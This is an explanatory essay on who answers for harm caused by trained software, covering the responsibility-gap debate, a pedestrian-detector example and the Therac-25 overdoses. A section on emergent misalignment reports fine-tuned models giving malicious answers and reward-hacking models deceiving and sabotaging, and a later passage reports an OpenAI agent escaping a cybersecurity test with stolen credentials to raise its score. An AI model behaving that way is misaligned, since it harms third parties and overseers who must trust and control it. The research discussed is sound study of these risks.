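# Accountability when software behaviour is learned rather than written by programmers

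## What is different about behaviour that was learned?

Accountability for software concerns who must answer when a program causes harm. For most of the history of computing, an investigator could start by reading the instructions that a programmer had written and the machine had carried out. A growing share of software is now trained instead. People choose examples and a numerical score, and an optimisation process adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the system scores well on the examples. The parameters determine what the system does. Pedestrian detectors in cars, many tools that rank job applicants, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are all trained systems. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to use in a particular setting is its deployer. One company may be both.

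European law already makes a similar distinction. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act on the European Commission's site, excludes from the law's definition of AI any system that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The distinction is not identical, because the passage also counts as AI some systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded by hand.

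### Accountability, blame and liability

Accountability differs from moral responsibility and liability, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the European Union, defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates accountability from merely providing information. A company that publishes a long report about its model is being transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can question the report and act on the answers.

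Moral responsibility is about whether praise or blame would be fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some control over the outcome, knew or could have known what might follow, and acted freely. Learned behaviour makes the first two conditions harder to meet. Some philosophers conclude that this creates a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

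Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It can exist without blame, since strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. Suppose a car fails to brake and injures someone. A regulator may make the manufacturer explain the design and recall the model, which is accountability. An engineer who hid a failed test deserves blame. Under strict liability, a court may order the company to pay even if everyone who worked there took care.

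### One braking decision, written and trained

A car heading towards a pedestrian at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop if its brakes slow it at a constant rate a. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 8 m/s², that is 400/16, or 25 metres. A programmer can turn this into a rule that the car brakes if the pedestrian is closer than v²/2a.

People chose every part of the rule, including the comparison between the gap and the stopping distance, and the deceleration of 8 m/s², which suits a dry road. On a wet road the car might slow at only 5 m/s². It then needs 40 metres to stop, but it starts braking at 25 and reaches the pedestrian still moving at about 12 metres per second. Quite possibly nobody at the company considered a wet road. An investigator can still read the number 8 and ask who put it there and why it did not change with the weather.

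In the trained version, a camera feeds a neural network that gives each object in view a score between 0 and 1 for being a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the score is above 0.5. One evening a person crosses the road, the network gives a score of 0.31, and the car does not brake. Here too, people made choices. They collected and labelled the footage, decided how heavily to penalise a missed pedestrian, and set the threshold at 0.5, but nobody chose the score of 0.31. A threshold of 0.3 would have detected this person, but it would also have made the car brake hard for more shadows and signposts, so whoever set the threshold was trading missed pedestrians against needless braking across all journeys.

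That number is the product of one small step that training repeats a great many times:

w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the parameters, and L is the objective function, in this case a loss, which rises as the detector's scores get worse. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise for a slight increase in each parameter separately. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size. The minus sign moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

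A toy pedestrian detector has a single parameter, w, and its score is the standard logistic function of w times the input. One training photograph has an input of 1 and the label "pedestrian", and the detector's score for it is 0.31. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer, here 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 0.31 − 1, or −0.69. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step adds 0.069 to w, which raises the score for that photograph to about 0.325. Training then moves on to the next photograph.

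A real detector has millions of parameters, and every photograph's score depends on many of them. A training step that raises one score therefore shifts others a little, including the scores of scenes that appear nowhere in the training data. Developers watch the loss and test samples of the output, but they do not review and approve each step's effect on particular scenes, such as a pedestrian at dusk.

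### What people still author

A trained system still has human authors. Hilbert (2026) points out in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that all machine learning starts from an objective somebody chose, and that further human choices shape the system at every later stage. In traditional programming, people supply data and a procedure, whereas in machine learning they supply data and a goal, and the computer works out the procedure.

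| What people author | In a pedestrian detector | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The penalties for misses and false alarms | Predicting the next word, then earning a reward |
| Data | Which streets, weather and hours to film, and the labels | Which web pages, books and code to include |
| Architecture | The size and layout of the network | The same |
| Human ratings | Usually none beyond the labels | Raters' judgements of which answers are better |
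| Further training | Extra footage from a new city | Fine-tuning on the documents of one trade |
| System prompt | None | Standing instructions that precede each conversation |
| Thresholds | The score at which the car brakes | The score at which a filter blocks an answer |
| Release tests | Track trials and their pass marks | Sets of test questions and their pass marks |

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker shapes the odds without choosing any particular roll. The comparison also fits the detector, since the developer's choices made a low score for that pedestrian more or less likely. But it overstates how much the developer of a large model can know about the odds. The maker of an ordinary die can work them out beforehand, while the developer can only estimate them by sampling, because there are far too many possible inputs to check.

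Training meant to shape a model's behaviour in one setting can also change it in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of the GPT-5.1 model. The company eventually traced this to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage playful style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins, and it did so in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Although the reward applied only under that personality, such mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate without it, and some of the affected answers were included in later training data.

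Someone at OpenAI wrote the reward that led the model to mention goblins, although nobody had asked for that behaviour. The company fixed it by changing things that people create: it retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of the creatures.

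### What written code supplies

When programmers write a braking rule, an investigator can usually find the line responsible, and the file's history normally records who last changed it and when. A trained detector has parameters instead, and no single one of them means "pedestrian in a dark coat". Investigators have to trace its behaviour to causes through experiments and statistics. In the goblin case, OpenAI had to compare large numbers of outputs with and without the word.

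Code also records the programmer's decision about what the car should do when a pedestrian stands 24 metres ahead. Programmers don't foresee every case, such as the wet road, but the rule they wrote still covers it, and anyone who reads the rule can work out beforehand what the car will do there. The result for the person who scored 0.31 happened to come from a combination of decisions about footage, penalties and a threshold, and nobody had decided what should happen in that case.

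The written rule can also serve as a specification to test against. A tester can place a dummy at 24.9 metres and another at 25.1, and check whether the car brakes correctly. "Recognise pedestrians" is much harder to test, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels; if anyone could, there would be little need for training. The tester has to use a sample instead, and might find that the detector catches 99% of the pedestrians in it, but can't tell from that figure whether it will catch a particular person crossing the road tonight.

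Most products mix the two kinds of software. In the car, a trained part produces the score, a written line compares it with 0.5, and a written formula calculates the stopping distance. On the evening of the accident, the formula was correct but was never used. The threshold is the easiest part for an investigator to criticise because anyone can read it, although the fault may lie in the footage. System prompts make the two kinds harder to separate. A person writes them in plain language, as OpenAI did for Codex, but the model's response to them is learned, so an instruction in a prompt does not guarantee behaviour the way a line of code does.

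### Emergent misalignment

The goblins were harmless, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a similar spread in which training on one narrow bad habit produced malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They named this emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which means they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describes the examples as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the original researchers, adds that the users had not asked for flaws and the answers did not warn of them.

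The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. Some of the answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Nobody had written, labelled or rewarded such answers. Training the model to write flawed code had changed parameters that it also used for other subjects.

How often this happened depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers found bad answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is fairer because the researchers chose those questions before seeing the results.

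Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the model learned from secure code written for the same requests. In the other, it learned from the same flawed code, but the users asked for it openly and for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggested that the misalignment depended on whether the examples implied bad intentions.

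In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on four models. They asked each model the eight selected questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The results are average grades, not rates of bad answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
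| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also cost the two Qwen models some points, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning of any sort.

The effect does not appear consistently in all models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect in both training runs for only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models of up to 70 billion parameters on 13 training sets. On their scale, 0 means that fine-tuning changed nothing and 1 is the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Scores had no clear link to model size. The two newest models changed least, though for Qwen3.8 the reason may be that the fine-tuning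 method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 overall but scored 0.425 for deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no bad answers to the original eight questions, but discriminatory answers rose on a separate test.

Wang and colleagues got the same result without code, using wrong advice on health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same topics did no harm. The result also appeared when they rewarded a model for bad answers instead of showing it examples. A more realistic trigger is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended. Anthropic found that models that learned to do this in real programming environments went on to deceive and sabotage, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.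 *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that misalignment rose as models began to hack their rewards, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to.

Developers have some control over the outcome. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before it became misaligned, so stopping early often avoided the problem. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow task fell in most of their runs. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the task equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. The two results may be compatible, because the loss can keep falling after the model's skill at the task has levelled off.

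It is harder to judge whether a repair has worked. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless conversations into the training data and got models that passed the usual tests but failed slightly altered ones. When insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Even the control in which the flaws were openly requested looks weaker now, because GPT-4.1, trained on that data, gave bad answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing. A clean result on a release test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, particularly if the test looks nothing like the training data.

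Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, called a "toxic persona", that they could strengthen to make GPT-4o misaligned and weaken to restore a misaligned copy. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns in open models to stories about villains and domination in the web text used for the original training. If they are right, the model acquired the patterns behind its misalignment before anyone showed it insecure code, from documents that no one had chosen for that purpose. Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters separate. According to Domingues and colleagues, each explanation rests on a different combination of models and data, and nobody can yet test one against another.

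## Can anyone be blamed for behaviour nobody foresaw?

Nobody at OpenAI planned for its models to mention goblins, and the flawed code that produced emergent misalignment contained no praise of Nazis. If either behaviour had injured someone, the people who trained the model could have said they had no way of knowing it would happen. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the article that gave the problem its name, Andreas Matthias argued that this defence is often a good one.

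### Matthias's argument from control

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it.
2. Control over a machine requires being able to predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict what a machine will do once it learns from its own experience.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

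Matthias defines control as knowing the facts surrounding an action and being able to choose freely among alternatives in light of them. He uses operating manuals to link control to prediction. A manual lists what a device will do, and an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility from the manufacturer. Everyday objects have unwritten manuals. If someone burns down a house with an ordinary candle, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules during use.

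In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the cost. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns by storing pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was. If it drives into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

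Matthias describes a gradual change in the programmer's role. The traditional programmer is a "coder" who writes every statement and can explain and correct it. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer controls the order of execution but can still read the rules. A neural network has a matrix of weights in place of readable rules. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so anyone who builds one to learn while in use has to permit some errors. Genetic programming produces programs by variation and selection, which puts machine-written code between the programmer and the product. By this stage the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms".

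The argument applies most directly to machines that keep learning after release. If a developer fixes a pedestrian detector's parameters before selling the car, it could in principle have run the detector on any given scene beforehand. In that case, the developer lacks foresight because there are too many scenes to try.

In another of Matthias's examples, a lift system in an office tower keeps adapting to traffic, and one day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. Matthias holds that the manufacturer could not have predicted this and so cannot justly be held responsible. But an engineer could have seen that somebody might be stranded, though not who or when, from the system's objective, which Matthias gives as minimal overall waiting time. Suppose 100 people would each wait one minute. Making one of them wait 30 minutes while cutting the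 others' wait to 40 seconds adds 1,740 seconds for one person and saves 1,980 seconds for the other 99, so the total falls. If the engineers had chosen to minimise the sum of the squared waiting times, the same change would have greatly increased the total.

Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. This standard is very demanding. A doctor cannot predict which patient will suffer a drug's known side effect, but is still accountable for the decision to prescribe it. Much of the later dispute is about whether people must be able to foresee the particular event or only the kind of event.

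### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned and that the AI had full knowledge of the situation and reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

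Even if the programmers never warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, Sparrow thinks that blaming them for a system that learns and chooses for itself would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems easier to blame, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, but this weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, and Sparrow expects no such machine in the foreseeable future. The closest comparison is with child soldiers, who act beyond their commander's control and are too young to be blamed themselves.

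Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must change its moral and legal practices.

Sparrow's argument depends on more than unpredictability. He concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being hard to predict, the comparison with artillery may be close enough to make the officer responsible. A detector that gives a pedestrian a score of 0.31 is hard to predict in this sense but has no goals of its own, so by Sparrow's reasoning whoever put it on the road could still be responsible for its errors.

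### Four gaps, with different causes

Both arguments concern blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) treat blame as only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

| Gap | What is missing | What learning contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom it is fair to blame for a wrong | Unpredictable behaviour, which gives people new and legitimate excuses |
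| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Opaque reasoning, as when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis that a network suggested |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | Some opacity, on top of outsourcing and commercial secrecy |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and act on their duty to prevent harm | Little directly; the causes are mostly training, culture and pressure at work |

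Learning is not the sole cause of any of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning, because so many people contributed to each decision. Learning widens that gap and the one in moral accountability. In public administration, the main change came when discretion moved from officials who met citizens in person to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's reporting on US welfare systems whose contractors could not or would not explain mistakes. Mistakes can go unexplained just as easily when a programmer wrote the rules.

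The gap in active responsibility arises before anything goes wrong. A manager at a technology company, for example, may sincerely believe that a convenient product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy or well-being are somebody else's concern, and a more predictable model would not change those beliefs.

### Is there a gap at all?

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that Matthias and Sparrow treat technology as if it developed by a logic of its own. Funders, engineers, regulators and the public influence what gets built, and they could insist on machines that people understand. Even if they accept a machine that nobody can control, they need not accept that nobody is responsible for it. Engineers already have professional duties for risky products, and strict liability already holds people responsible for outcomes they could not control. Johnson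 says that any gap in responsibility would therefore result from human choices.

This works well for accountability, which Johnson defines as Bovens does, because a society can decide who must explain a crash. It is less clear that a society can decide who deserves blame for one. Matthias objected that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, and a society's choosing to do so would not make it fair.

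In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap, and so disagrees with both those who want to halt AI and those who hope to bridge the gap. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more cautious and asks when a gap is supposed to occur. If an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks and it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame for her carelessness, even though she could not have predicted how it would behave. A gap could therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs then challenges believers in the gap to describe conduct that would deserve blame if a conventional machine did the damage, but not if an autonomous one did.

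The braking example suggests that blame may depend on whether reasonable care would have revealed the behaviour. A programmer who releases the rule v²/2a without working out what happens on a wet road has arguably been careless, because a few minutes with the formula would have shown the problem. A developer who releases a trained detector without knowing how it will score a particular figure at dusk may have taken every reasonable care, since nobody can read the score off the parameters and tests cover only a sample of cases. This leaves room for a small gap in responsibility, limited to harms that diligent testing missed.

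Königs also thinks that such gaps, if they exist, need not worry anyone much, and rejects the fear that they would encourage harmful behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, by contrast, think that people who can routinely escape blame have less reason to strive for safety. Champagne, in *Responsibility Plus Gap Equals Problem*, replies to Königs that a responsibility gap which bothers nobody is as nonsensical as a calamity which bothers nobody. This reply concerns the meaning of the words and leaves open how much damage a gap would do. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps. The dispute about incentives is partly factual, and the answer depends on what other pressures a company faces. A firm that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to prevent injuries whether or not anyone blames it.

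### Blame for releasing it anyway

People who could not foresee an accident may still have known that they were releasing something they could not predict. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that every harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real problem as machines that carry an unacceptable level of risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would likewise blame a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians, or a car company manager who approves a vehicle whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough. They are less sure about blaming the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

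Matthias had conceded something similar in a footnote, writing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but that this was "a different point". It is the more important point for most victims, since it identifies a person and a decision. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also supports it. People condemn the commander who sends children into battle partly because he can't control what they do there.

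This kind of blame is for taking a bad risk, so it doesn't apply when the risk was worth taking. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 pedestrians over some period, while cars trained to drive themselves would kill 40 despite every reasonable precaution. Releasing the cars may well be right, but some of the 40 might have survived with human drivers, and there may be nobody to blame for their deaths. Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such cases to a bridge that collapses although its builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept such cases, provided that failures are as rare as technically feasible and each person's risk is kept low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that there is still no settled standard of reasonable care for AI. They also warn against letting engineers alone set that standard, noting that courts have moved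 away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical negligence.

### Hilbert's layers of intention

Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, thinks the gap disappears once one traces the human choices behind a system. Even in "unsupervised" learning, which uses no labelled examples, a researcher decides what the system should get better at. Hilbert sorts these choices into five layers of intention and assigns each layer to particular people.

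| Layer | Who acts | What they choose | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developer | The reward or loss | The system's basic capabilities, tendencies and known failures |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | Data, architecture and human feedback | The same |
| 2. Deployment | Provider and deployer | Audience, system prompt, safeguards and warnings | Whether the setting was suitable |
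| 3. Use | User | Prompts, including deliberate misuse | Their instructions, and whether they heeded warnings |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Failing to act once signs of trouble appear |

The designers of a US tool for allocating extra health care had it predict patients' past costs rather than their medical needs. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same access. No malice was involved, but somebody had chosen cost as the target. In another of Hilbert's cases, a chatbot that can search the web receives a prompt about a school shooting, followed by searches for a particular school's map and for local gun shops. Hilbert places more of the responsibility on the company running the chatbot than on the original developer if that company had removed its memory between turns and deployed it without safeguards.

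The die comparison offers a way to grade blame. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will land upwards and so intends that result, while the maker of a fair six-sided die intends only the odds. Hilbert then supposes that rolling the same number five times running causes damage, and puts the chance at 0.01%, which is roughly right for one chosen number; for any number it is about 0.08%. The maker did not choose the streak but could calculate that streaks would happen, and might shift responsibility to the user by giving a clear warning. Culpability therefore depends on how specific a person's intention was and on what they knew or should have known about the risk. The grades are those of US criminal law, from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. How to divide the total blame among the layers is a further problem.

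Sparrow and Hilbert both use parents as an analogy, but Sparrow imagines children who have left home, while Hilbert imagines a parent who lends a car to a 15-year-old learner. That parent may be liable for an accident despite being unable to control every turn of the wheel. Hilbert's analogy suits a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can retrain or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy personality. Sparrow's is a better fit for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

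Hilbert says that the chain of intention would break only if a system rewrote its own objectives so completely that none of them derived from anything a human had chosen, and that no existing system can do this. When one model generates the rewards for training another, the chain is longer but still unbroken. This exception is much narrower than Matthias's gap. It would not cover the lift, the robot dog or even genetic programming, because in each of them a person decides what counts as success.

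### Does choosing an objective mean intending the results?

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a cybersecurity test and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. According to Hilbert, it took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days in an attempt to score higher on the test. Its operators had made the score its goal and disabled some safeguards to measure its full ability, but they had not chosen the break-in.

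Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. This is a good reply to a company that rewards a chatbot for keeping users talking, sees that it does so by making them emotionally dependent, and leaves the reward in place, because dependence has by then become part of the company's plan. Anscombe's principle does not cover results nobody thought of, since people cannot choose a means that has not occurred to them. The agent's training and the situation led it to the break-in. OpenAI's test would have worked as well without the break-in, and the Nerdy personality would have been just as playful without goblins.

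Choosing an objective does not amount to intending whatever follows from it. Hilbert can accept this, because the account requires that deliberate decisions made a category of harm foreseeable, not that anyone intended a specific output. Responsibility then depends mostly on foreseeability, and intention mainly identifies whose foresight to examine. Hilbert is also not entirely consistent about surprises, saying in one place that unforeseeability weakens responsibility and in another that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a given goal deepens it. Both can be true only if the person who set the goal should have expected trouble of that kind, as people who disable a hacking agent's safeguards probably should.

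Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly it is described. Nobody could foresee that the detector would give that pedestrian a score of 0.31 that evening, but anyone could foresee that it would sometimes miss someone. If "the system will do something harmful" is specific enough, developers can foresee every accident and the test excuses nobody. "It will miss people in dark coats at dusk" is more useful, since a developer could have tested for it and filmed more footage. The right description also changes as knowledge spreads. A company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 could fairly have been surprised by malicious answers on other subjects, but a company that does so now has less excuse.

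### Who pays when nobody is to blame

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together and concludes that manufacturers can be neither blamed nor held liable. The conclusion about liability needs a separate argument. Königs distinguishes between blameworthiness, a moral duty to compensate someone for damage one has caused, and legal liability. The premise that responsibility requires control is plausible for blame because blame condemns a person. Compensation determines who bears a loss that has already happened, and there can be good reasons to make even a careful company pay, for instance that it put the car on the road and earns money from it.

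Compensation does not do everything that blame does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may treat it as a running cost, and that liability does not address risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody. These are reasons to keep professional duties and public scrutiny alongside liability, not to leave victims unpaid.

Somebody always bears the loss. In Matthias's Mars example, society as a whole bore it, and a footnote mentions taxes and insurance as ways of spreading such costs. If the law requires nobody to pay for an injured pedestrian's treatment, and no insurance covers it, the pedestrian pays. That outcome also needs a justification, and lack of control is not one, because the pedestrian had even less control over the detector than the company did.

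## How is responsibility divided among the many people who shape a system?

If an injured pedestrian should not have to bear the loss, somebody else must, and it could be any of the many people who shaped the trained system. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the same difficulty in government and called it the problem of many hands. He observed that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

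Thompson prefers to judge each official separately, asking whether that person helped to cause the result and whether they acted willingly. An official might answer the first question with an excuse such as "someone else would have done it" and the second with one such as "nobody told me", and Thompson's method is to work out when these excuses succeed. Thompson rejects the two usual approaches. Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is in charge, who may have had no way of knowing what went wrong, while collective responsibility blames the whole group, which lets each member avoid individual blame.

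To apply this to software, an investigator has to know who decided what. That can be very hard to find out, even when programmers write every line by hand.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

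The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the machine used about 100 times as much beam current and fired the beam through a target and a thick filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The great danger was that the machine would fire an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

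The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of the job to software and decided not to keep all the hardware protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 in a billion, without explaining where the number came from.

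One error in the software needed a fast typist to set it off:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, filled in the rest of the screen, and the program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One routine read the mode and began setting up the beam for X-rays. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen.
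4. Another routine read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The first routine had already read the mode and missed the change.
5. The screen showed "beam ready". The program apparently had no check that the beam and the turntable matched.

AECL had several chances to find out that something was wrong.

| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
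| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Suspected a faulty switch, changed it, and claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Wrote that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and that it knew of no other cases |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |

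The Therac-25 patient in Marietta told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal treatment was about 200. In Yakima, the staff had no reason to suspect the machine, because AECL had told them that its safety had greatly improved and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. They even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the marks on her skin.

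In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. *Medical Devices*, a later account of the case, adds that AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The screen indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation, so the operator pressed a key to continue, as she usually did when the machine paused. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she could not tell that the patient was trying to get off the table. He died five months later.

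Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and had her repeat what she had typed. After much practice, they could produce Malfunction 54 whenever they wanted. Leveson and Turner report that an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

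The problem of many hands arose here even though a single programmer had written the code. He had not decided on his own to leave out the interlocks, exclude programming errors from the safety analysis or tell hospitals that overdoses were impossible. He left AECL in 1986, and lawyers in one of the lawsuits could not get any information from the company about his education or experience. The case settled before he testified.

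The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students practised on the machine, and traced this to their unusual ways of correcting mistakes. Protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so the error was only a nuisance. The lack of such circuits on the Tyler machine was therefore at least as important as the faulty code.

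Written code did help once somebody looked at it, because AECL could explain to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which routine had read which variable, and a programmer could correct that error. But the software had other faults, and a sixth patient received an overdose in Yakima nine months after Hager's discovery. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each error as it appeared did not make the machine safe. They also point out that users, not the manufacturer, found the problems. At the time, US rules required manufacturers but not hospitals to report serious injuries, and each hospital knew mainly about its own patients.

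### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines how machine learning has affected each one.

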